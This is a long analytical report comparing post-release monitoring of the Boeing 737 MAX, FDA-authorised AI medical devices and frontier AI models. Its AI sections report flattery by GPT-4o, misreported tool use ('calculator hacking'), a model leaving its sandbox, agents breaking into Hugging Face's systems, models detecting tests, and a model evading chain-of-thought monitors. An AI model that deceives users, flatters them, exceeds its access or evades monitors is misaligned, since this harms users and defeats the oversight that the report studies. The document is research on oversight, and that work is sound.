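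Boeing analysed the effects of single and multiple failures before it altered MCAS during flight testing, but did not repeat the analysis for the altered version. The FAA therefore certified the altered version partly on evidence about the earlier one, which is a risk for any product that changes during review. Boeing reviewed its own work in December 2018 and concluded that the omission had broken no rule.

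The inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee took this as proof that the process was at fault, since an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice. But Dickson told the committee that the system was not broken, although he accepted that communication had been fragmented and some of the data had been poor.

The FAA defended delegation mainly on practical grounds. Boeing's unit was larger than the FAA's whole certification service of some 1,300 people. Replacing it with FAA staff would have meant more than doubling that service for a single manufacturer, while competing with Boeing to hire the same engineers. The FAA also argued that comparing the 45 people in its oversight office with the unit's 1,500 members was misleading, because the office oversaw Boeing's system, while Boeing trained and supervised the members.

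The FAA also made some of the worst decisions itself rather than delegating them to Boeing. Its staff took MCAS out of the emergency directive, used the 1% figure for pilot failure and let the fleet keep flying. At the December 2019 hearing, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, described cases on other Boeing aircraft in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's safety specialists. Delegation helps explain how a dangerous design was certified, but much less about why flights continued for the 132 days between the crashes, when the FAA knew about the fault and had full authority to stop them.

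### Changes to delegation

The FAA took back some of the work without ending delegation. It reviewed the redesigned flight controls itself before approving them. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), it also kept the power to issue airworthiness certificates for all MAX aircraft built since the grounding, and its staff would inspect each one in person. The agency told the committee that it had become more involved in system safety and software development and would appoint a single manager for each certification project. It also planned to hire more specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

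Congress passed bipartisan legislation after the inquiry (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report*, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's second report, but two were still open in June 2026, more than five years later. One is to update the rule for certifying changed versions of existing aircraft, such as the MAX, so that it deals properly with new technology.

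### Twenty months on the ground

The grounding lasted 616 days. Boeing's redesigned software compares readings from two sensors and switches off the automatic trim function that includes MCAS if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how far the automatic system can push the nose down. As a further safeguard, Boeing later made the aircraft's two flight control computers work at the same time.

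The FAA and Boeing tested how this design handled failures between late 2019 and August 2020. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests in December 2019, and the certification flight test followed in the week of 29 June 2020. The FAA finished auditing the software development process on 14 September. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October. The FAA reviewed them in 32 days, approving the design on 17 November, and lifted the grounding the next day. Most of the time went into redesign, testing and fixing faults found in testing.

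Some of those faults were unrelated to the crashes. In January 2020, the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update, although simulator tests had shown no such problem. In April, Boeing said it had to fix another fault that could cause a runaway stabiliser independently of MCAS. Boeing's original forecast of six weeks would have left little time to find problems like these.

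Outside experts worked alongside the FAA. The panel from ten authorities delivered its recommendations in October 2019, and a technical board with members from NASA, the Air Force and other agencies reviewed Boeing's changes as the company developed them. Authorities from Canada, Europe and Brazil helped evaluate the new pilot training.

### Who did the monitoring, and how long it took

The table divides the case into the six monitoring functions. Its day counts start from the Lion Air crash, except for the length of the grounding.

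| Function | Who performed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Investigators, Boeing and the FAA | Crash known the same day; sensor fault identified within 9 days |
| Triage | FAA | 9 days to an emergency directive |
| Finding the cause | FAA and Boeing at first; Indonesian investigators, with US help, for the final report | Working explanation within days; final report after 361 days |
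| Deciding whether the risk was acceptable | FAA | Estimate reviewed on day 43; decision to keep flying reversed on day 135 |
| Re-evaluating the new version | FAA and Boeing, with foreign authorities and outside experts | Most of the 616-day grounding |
| Correction | FAA for the directive and the grounding; Boeing for the redesign | Warning on day 9; grounding on day 135; return to service from day 751 |

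Detection was fast because nobody can overlook an airliner crash and flight recorders preserve evidence of the fault. A full account of the cause took a year, and the FAA decided that the risk was unacceptable only after more than four months and a second crash. The directive left the software unchanged, so passengers remained exposed to the fault until the grounding. Until then, their safety depended on crews recognising the fault in time, and the FAA had little evidence that they would.

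## Medical devices: approving future software updates in advance

When makers of medical software retrain a model, their safety evidence may describe an earlier version, as Boeing's did after it altered MCAS. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, lets makers agree on the tests with it before they change the model. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes the plan covers without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed test procedure.

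### The law and the three parts of a plan

A device maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which removes that requirement for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The agency had proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019.

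The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), released on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). It replaced a December 2024 edition with the same title and keeps the same three parts. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. The FDA's draft guidance for all types of device, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), took the same approach, and the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final version as planned.

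The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might retrain the model on new data, add a compatible scanner or improve results for a group of patients on whom the maker previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether the changes will be automatic or manual.

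The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and release the update. It must link each change to a test. The maker must never use the test data for training, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The protocol also covers monitoring in real use and, where relevant, the conditions for returning to an earlier version.

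In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and shows how the tests will control those risks.

If the maker and the FDA can't resolve problems with a plan, the agency may authorise the device without it. If the maker departs from a plan that is in force, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction.

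### Fibresolve: one device and its first planned update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria of Berkeley, California, is software that analyses lung CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that doctors struggle to distinguish from some 200 others. It gives one of two results, "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists weigh the result with other evidence before they decide whether to order invasive tests.

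Imvaria applied for authorisation on 29 June 2022. The FDA (2024) granted it on 12 January 2024, 562 days later, through the route for new types of device. The company applied to add a change control plan on 30 June 2025, and the FDA cleared the application on 7 November, after 130 days. Each is a single case, but the second gives some idea of the wait that a maker with a plan can avoid at each later update. One of the FDA's standard routes for changing a high-risk device is the "180-day supplement". The 130-day wait is 2.7 times the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index and about five times the average gap between Anthropic's launches.

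The plan lets Imvaria release the updates it covers without waiting for the FDA, but the company must still do the retraining and testing. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), Imvaria may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as age, sex and lung function alongside the CT scan. Each update must undergo the same kind of statistical assessment as the original device and prove at least non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

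*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such update. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. Version 2 adds a second model that combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these inputs is missing, version 1 analyses only the scan. The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation in 2024, but the FDA's records show that Imvaria added it in November 2025.

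The company ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. Sensitivity is the share of IPF patients the software flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag. The plan required version 2 to stay within a margin of 10 percentage points on both measures, after allowing for chance.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
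|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. It found three more of the 83 IPF patients and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217, but these gains are too small to show that it is better.

A margin of 10 points is generous for a device that starts at 41% sensitivity. Small losses could also add up if the company compared each version only with the one before. In one of its hypothetical examples, the FDA avoids this by comparing the update with the original device. Fibresolve instead limits the decline by requiring every version to meet fixed overall thresholds as well, which the study gives as sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. By a rough calculation, a version must correctly identify about 33 of the 83 IPF patients to show statistically that its sensitivity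 exceeds 30%. Version 1 identified 34, so on this set of patients the fixed threshold leaves far less room for decline than the 10-point margin.

In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA "disagrees with these endpoints" from the original test because the study compared the device's sensitivity with that of a cautious panel of experts but its specificity with a fixed figure of 80%, and both choices favoured the device. The scans were also old, from 2005 to 2018. The FDA still found a small probable benefit and authorised the device, but it required a further study on modern scans after release. Imvaria then tested version 2 on the same 300 patients. An update plan can therefore repeat the faults of the first test, and a company that keeps reusing one set of patients will gradually learn which changes do well on it.

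If an update fails its test, the company can't release it under the plan. It can keep the current version in service, since the FDA does not treat an unused permission as a deviation, or it can submit a new application. It can also adjust the model and test again, but repeated tests on the same patients make it more likely that an update will pass by chance. If the company changes the test itself, it usually has to apply again. In one FDA example, a company planned to retrain its ventilator software but then had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

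The FDA recommends telling users that the device relies on machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. A version history can help keep users informed. A doctor using Fibresolve would need to know that the result may now depend partly on a breathing test.

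### Few plans, and little monitoring of gradual decline

Plans for approving future updates in advance were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted them in 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised that year, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. Between 1995 and June 2026, the FDA authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after it reaches the market. Makers generally still lock the model after authorisation.

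One likely reason is that makers can't always foresee their updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) points out that a plan covers only changes a maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate theirs. The reform would introduce such plans into EU device law. The EU AI Act already exempts predefined changes from a new conformity assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition would let a maker present almost any new model as a planned change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) stresses that a plan in the US does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted model replacement.

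Plans also do little about data drift, which may set in when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients. *AEGIS* explains that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual decline because it does not count as a reportable event. A live certification, which an assessor would downgrade when the facts behind it changed, would at least be designed for this problem. The FDA asks makers to explain in their protocols how and how often they will monitor changes in safety and effectiveness. A 2025 FDA draft guidance, which *From Bench to Bedside* discusses, also covers monitoring for data drift.

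The maker itself tests the update, decides whether the result meets the criteria and files the evidence in its own quality system. If it later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. This delegation raises the same question of independence that investigators raised about Boeing, although the maker has less room for judgement than Boeing's staff had because the FDA has fixed the pass mark beforehand. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. The study of 2024 authorisations found that only 77 of 168 public summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data.

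### Frontier updates that could fit a plan

Frontier developers have more reason than device makers to want advance approval. If a regulator had started a 130-day review of Anthropic's Fable 5 on its launch day, 9 June 2026, the review would have ended on 17 October, after at least four more launches.

The FDA's method works when a product has a bounded use, a known measure of performance and changes that its maker can describe beforehand. Safety classifiers come close to meeting these conditions. They are separate, smaller models that screen requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Each has one job, and testers can measure how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. In a similar example from the FDA, the maker of patient-monitoring software may retrain it to reduce false alarms if it still detects nearly as many emergencies. Anthropic's change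 to Fable 5's biology safeguards also reduced false alarms and might have qualified under a plan like that.

The margin could be much tighter than 10 points. If a classifier blocks 95% of 10,000 independent test requests, the sampling error is only about 0.4 points either way. The harder problem is that attackers, unlike lung disease, adapt. Someone who finds a reliable way around a classifier can share it with thousands of people, and the average score on last month's attacks would hardly change. A plan for classifiers would therefore need to test every update against new attacks, preferably from testers who don't work for the developer, and fail any update that has even one reliable bypass.

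Changes that only make a model faster could also qualify. In one FDA example, imaging software becomes 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, and its maker needs no new application. A language model's developer would have to show that the faster version gives equivalent answers and refuses the same dangerous requests. This should be easy if the weights and settings stay the same and only the hardware changes. Lowering the reasoning effort, as Anthropic reportedly did in Claude Code, also saves time, but it affects the answers too, so it would not count as only a speed change.

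Dated builds of the same model, such as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Flash, are harder to classify. A developer might argue that a build with almost the same index score as the last one was a routine update, but the score could stay nearly the same even if the model had improved greatly at one dangerous skill. The plan would have to require separate tests of dangerous skills.

### Why a more capable model does not fit

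A new flagship model doesn't meet the condition of a bounded use. People use it to write software, study chemistry and plan holidays, and the developer can't list every use in advance. The developer also releases the model largely for capabilities its predecessor lacked.

The patient-monitoring example shows how the FDA treats that kind of change. The maker retrains the software to improve its detection of emergencies. The new version matches the old one on the planned measures and can also predict an emergency before it begins, which the maker wants to advertise. The FDA would require a new application because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. Scores on the detection task don't measure how often the predictions are wrong.

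A frontier model's new ability matters even if the developer never advertises it. A medical device that can predict emergencies is unlikely to do much harm if nobody sees the predictions, but a chatbot that can now find security flaws will do so for any user who asks and gets past the safeguards. The FDA's emphasis on intended use would therefore be too weak for frontier models. A plan would have to cover what the model can do, whatever the developer sells it for.

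### Fixing the tests without predicting the model

Supporters of advance approval reasonably reply that a plan could specify the tests, the limits and the consequences of exceeding them without having to predict what the next model can do. A developer might agree to run a fixed set of cyber, biology and sandbox tests on every new model, release the models that stay within the limits and hold back the rest.

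The Fibresolve plan gives this reply some support, because it lets Imvaria replace the model's architecture without saying which new architecture it will use. The FDA could leave the design open because it had settled how to judge the result. Anthropic's sandbox test could serve a similar purpose. If the limit for each new model had been how often its predecessor left the sandbox, both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 would have passed.

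But Fibresolve can give only two answers, whatever its architecture, and doctors know the consequences if either is wrong. A new frontier model can cause harm in ways that nobody has written a test for. The latest models' remarks about being evaluated also make the sandbox result less reliable. A limit set relative to the previous model can be too lenient. Mythos 5.1 would have passed even though it left its sandbox in about a fifth of scenarios, so the plan would need absolute limits too.

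The plan could include a catch-all rule that any unexpected ability stops the release, as in the FDA's patient monitor example, but someone would have to notice the ability first. The monitor's maker notices it during testing. A frontier developer would need people to explore each new model without a fixed script, which would take time the plan was supposed to save.

The argument for advance approval better supports stopping a release than allowing one. If a model exceeds a limit that everyone accepted beforehand, the developer has good reason to hold it back at once, without another debate about whether the risk is acceptable. If a more capable model passes the tests, someone still has to judge whether they cover what is new about it. Nobody can make that judgement before the model exists, though it could be quick for a small gain and slow for a large one.

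It also matters who enforces the plan. Imvaria had to get the FDA to agree to its tests, so it can't quietly relax them when an update falls short. A frontier developer that wrote and approved its own plan could relax its limits as soon as a valuable model failed to meet them.

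## Automated monitoring, from the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after the update had done well on release tests that the company writes and applies itself. Within days users were complaining that the model flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. The company published two accounts of the episode, which show fairly clearly what the automated checks did and what they missed.

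### An update with good test results

Each new version of GPT-4o went through several kinds of check, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests scored it on maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. Finally, an A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the current version.

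The April version did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of praising users and agreeing with them whatever they say. OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while but had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

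The A/B test was also not fully independent of the update, which had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same ratings, so a model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will probably do well on them even if its answers have got worse. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

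ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. Some of them soon got responses that were worse than flattery. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats from Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

### Five days from release to rollback

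OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began rolling every user back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

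OpenAI had removed the update about five days after the first users received it. By comparison, EU law gives an airline captain three days just to report a malfunction. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the previous version and knew how that version behaved in use. It did not need to know the cause first, and on 2 May it still called its explanation an early assessment.

Much of the re-evaluation of the new version was automated, and the results were misleading because no test measured flattery. Automated systems also collected the usage data that staff watched over the weekend. People noticed the problem, judged how serious it was, looked for the cause and ordered the correction. But people had also mistakenly decided to launch. Testers had noticed a real warning sign, and OpenAI had no rule that gave it enough weight to stop a release.

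OpenAI changed that rule and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback.

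### Screening live traffic

Much of the automated monitoring in use by 2026 runs on live conversations, and the fastest kind is the safety classifier. Anthropic trained its first "constitutional" classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what Claude may discuss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But they added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

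The newer system works in two stages. A probe that requires very little computation examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. If an exchange looks suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together. In a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a conference paper on the system, reports the same refusal rate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many queries.

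The false refusal figure comes from real users, but the missed attack figure comes from testers. Anthropic can't measure missed attacks on live traffic in the same way, because undetected attacks don't get counted.

These classifiers can detect a problem and block the answer without waiting for a person. This is reasonable when a mistake does little more than deny a user an answer. The classifiers are also narrow. A system that Anthropic built mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would not have detected that GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

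Developers can look for wider changes by analysing conversations in bulk. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information. A GPT-5 model then graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The researchers published only overall rates and comparisons.

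The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one release than between that release and the next. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this, which is another reason to count such adjustments as new versions. For the largest changes, the switch to a new release mattered more.

The privacy rules also limit what this analysis can find. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and all use of OpenAI's coding tool and API. The sample would probably not have included a case of an AI agent damaging a company's database.

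### Replaying old conversations on a new model

Monitoring live traffic can reveal a problem only after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for problems earlier. The company takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers. The rate of a certain kind of misbehaviour in these answers, such as 15 in every 100,000, is the forecast for the released model. OpenAI can later run the same grader on real traffic to measure the forecast's error.

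Across three releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would have been forecast as about 15 or 7. Replay was particularly good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's older tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, which is hardly better than chance. The comparison rests on at most 27 cases, covering nine kinds of misbehaviour in each of the three releases.

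Replay did less well against the guess that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it beat the guess on eight. Developers most need forecasts of these large changes, although they can't know in advance which rates will change.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser tool and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers blame differences between the replay system and the live service. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

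A grader can count only the misbehaviour it has instructions to look for, so OpenAI adds an automated audit, in which software searches the replayed answers for problems nobody has listed yet. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers one fairly common behaviour and the researchers ran the test afterwards. Replay might also have caught the flattery of April 2025, because it uses ordinary conversations and doesn't depend on users' ratings. But someone would have needed to treat flattery as a problem, and flattery is usually harder to define than the misbehaviour the audit looks for.

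Other automated audits put a model in invented situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models did office tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. Without the standard instructions about asking users for confirmation, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unwanted outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.4% for Astra. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Because the instructions more than halved the earlier model's rate, a test without them would have exaggerated the difference that users see.

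OpenAI also tests models in long conversations with simulated users, including some about mental health and emotional reliance. In April 2025 it was researching emotional reliance, but its release checks did not yet cover it.

Replay is harder for agents because they take actions as well as answer. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original code and records of earlier tool calls, among other things.

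The Brazilian bank Nubank does something similar with its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and people had to keep adjusting it so that it stayed realistic as those systems changed.

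### Monitoring agents at work

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use. After each task, a model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and grades anything suspicious by severity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that by March 2026 the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of tasks. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. None reached the highest level, which is for serious cases such as coherent scheming against the company.

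That comes to about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read them all. The monitor also flagged every problem that employees reported separately. This is useful but incomplete evidence that it misses little, because employees and the monitor may miss the same problems.

The monitor could not stop an agent in the middle of a harmful action, because it checked the work afterwards. OpenAI hoped a faster version might one day check actions before agents took them. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, the monitor now alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI now also monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

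### How many clean conversations are enough

Popular AI services produce far more evidence than airlines do, and the amount needed to rule out a given failure rate is easy to calculate. If a model causes a certain harm in a fraction *p* of conversations, a reviewer who checks *n* conversations has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding no cases. This chance is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small, and it falls to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. A reviewer who finds no cases can therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

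The reviewer needs about 3 million clean conversations to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had only one conversation a week, spread evenly, the service would have produced that many in about an hour. Nubank's batches are much smaller, and a clean batch of 100 rules out only failure rates above 3%.

The rule has three conditions. The conversations must be independent, so a thousand copies of the same question count for little more than one. They must also contain no failures, and if the reviewer finds even one, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. Finally, the checks must be correct, which is the hardest condition to meet at this scale. If the checking software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a reviewer has to clear 3,000 false alarms before calling the sample clean. At five minutes per alarm,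 clearing an hour of traffic would take 250 hours.

Monitoring live traffic also detects problems only after users have had the conversations. Replay avoids this, but 3 million replayed conversations would be more than twice as many as OpenAI used in its whole study. The company says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer dangers, it still relies on tests designed to provoke them and on specialists who attack the model.

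### From a billion messages to 900 hours of review

A large service can also have too much data. Suppose it handles a billion messages a day, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are seriously harmful. A filter that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages would produce 900 true alerts and about a million false ones. A reviewer would have to open more than 1,100 alerts, on average, to find one harmful message.

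A second filter could examine only the flagged messages. The table assumes that it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, and that a person needs five minutes for each alert.

| Alerts per day | True | False | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one filter | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 83,400 hours |
| After two filters | 810 | about 10,000 | about 900 hours |

About 10,800 alerts remain, and one in 13 identifies a harmful message. Reviewing them would take 900 hours a day, or roughly 113 people working eight hours each, every day of the week. The filters would still miss 190 harmful messages a day.

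The number of harmful messages hardly affects the workload. If harmful messages were ten times rarer, people would still spend 840 hours a day on review, nearly all of it on false alarms. Halving the first filter's false alarms would cut the total to about 480 hours.

The 1% assumed for the second filter seems realistic, judging by Anthropic's system. That system's first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University. Since the whole system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, the later stage keeps roughly one false alarm in 110. The 0.1% assumed for the first filter is optimistic, since it is far below Anthropic's 5.5%. The calculation also assumes that the filters make different mistakes. If both tend to mistake a nurse's question about overdoses for a threat, the second will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

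A company can avoid human review by letting the software act alone. At a false-refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a billion messages a day would wrongly block about 500,000 a day. Many of those users could rephrase the question or ask elsewhere. The company would find it much harder to defend closing 500,000 accounts, or reporting their owners to the police, without a person looking first. As in flight-data monitoring, the software can flag a case at once, but the case may still have to wait for someone to judge it.

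### Harms that appear late or elsewhere

A better filter would not catch harm that leaves no trace in the conversation. Someone might quit a job with ChatGPT's encouragement and regret it three months later, but the conversation would show only that the user was happy with the answer. If someone gets working exploit code from a chatbot and uses it on another computer, the company may learn of the attack only from the victim or the police.

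In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its replay method still generates only one answer per conversation. Generating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but several turns are much shorter than months of daily use. Simulated users can make a conversation longer, but they don't have jobs or families that the advice could affect.

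Frequent releases make it harder to trace harms that develop slowly. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos line had a new version every 76.5 days on average, so a harm that takes three months of use to develop would usually appear after a switch to another model. Finding it would require complaints, surveys or medical reports, along with a record of which version each person used and when. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining automated monitoring of the parts of an AI system that change fast with periodic in-depth reviews.

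### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as either real use or a test. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations.

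A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was under evaluation. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and in only 0.018% of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

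Invented situations such as Astra's office tasks provide weaker evidence because a low failure rate may partly reflect good behaviour under observation. Replaying old conversations largely solves this problem for ordinary use, but those conversations contain few of the extreme situations that worry developers most. Developers usually have to invent such situations to test a model's behaviour in them, and the model may notice that they are invented.

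### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors of AI agents rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than its predecessor.

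The two findings are hard to separate. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare the models' behaviour at work, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But the graders identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model would receive fewer flags if it behaved better or if it revealed less there. Better behaviour is the more likely explanation for most of the drop, because Astra also did well on tests that measure its actions, such as the office tasks. Those tests can't show how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

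Monitors can catch some misbehaviour without seeing a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations with GPT-5 models and hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary misbehaviour in a chat is often visible in the answer, but deliberate deception may be visible only in the reasoning.

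Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending a design choice OpenAI had made in the model, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. He argued that competitors might go further even if OpenAI did not.

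## Reporting and review deadlines for frontier AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic do much of the monitoring of their own models and largely decide what to publish about it. Laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish some of their findings, or send them to a public authority, by set dates. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

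### What developers file before a release in the EU

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic.

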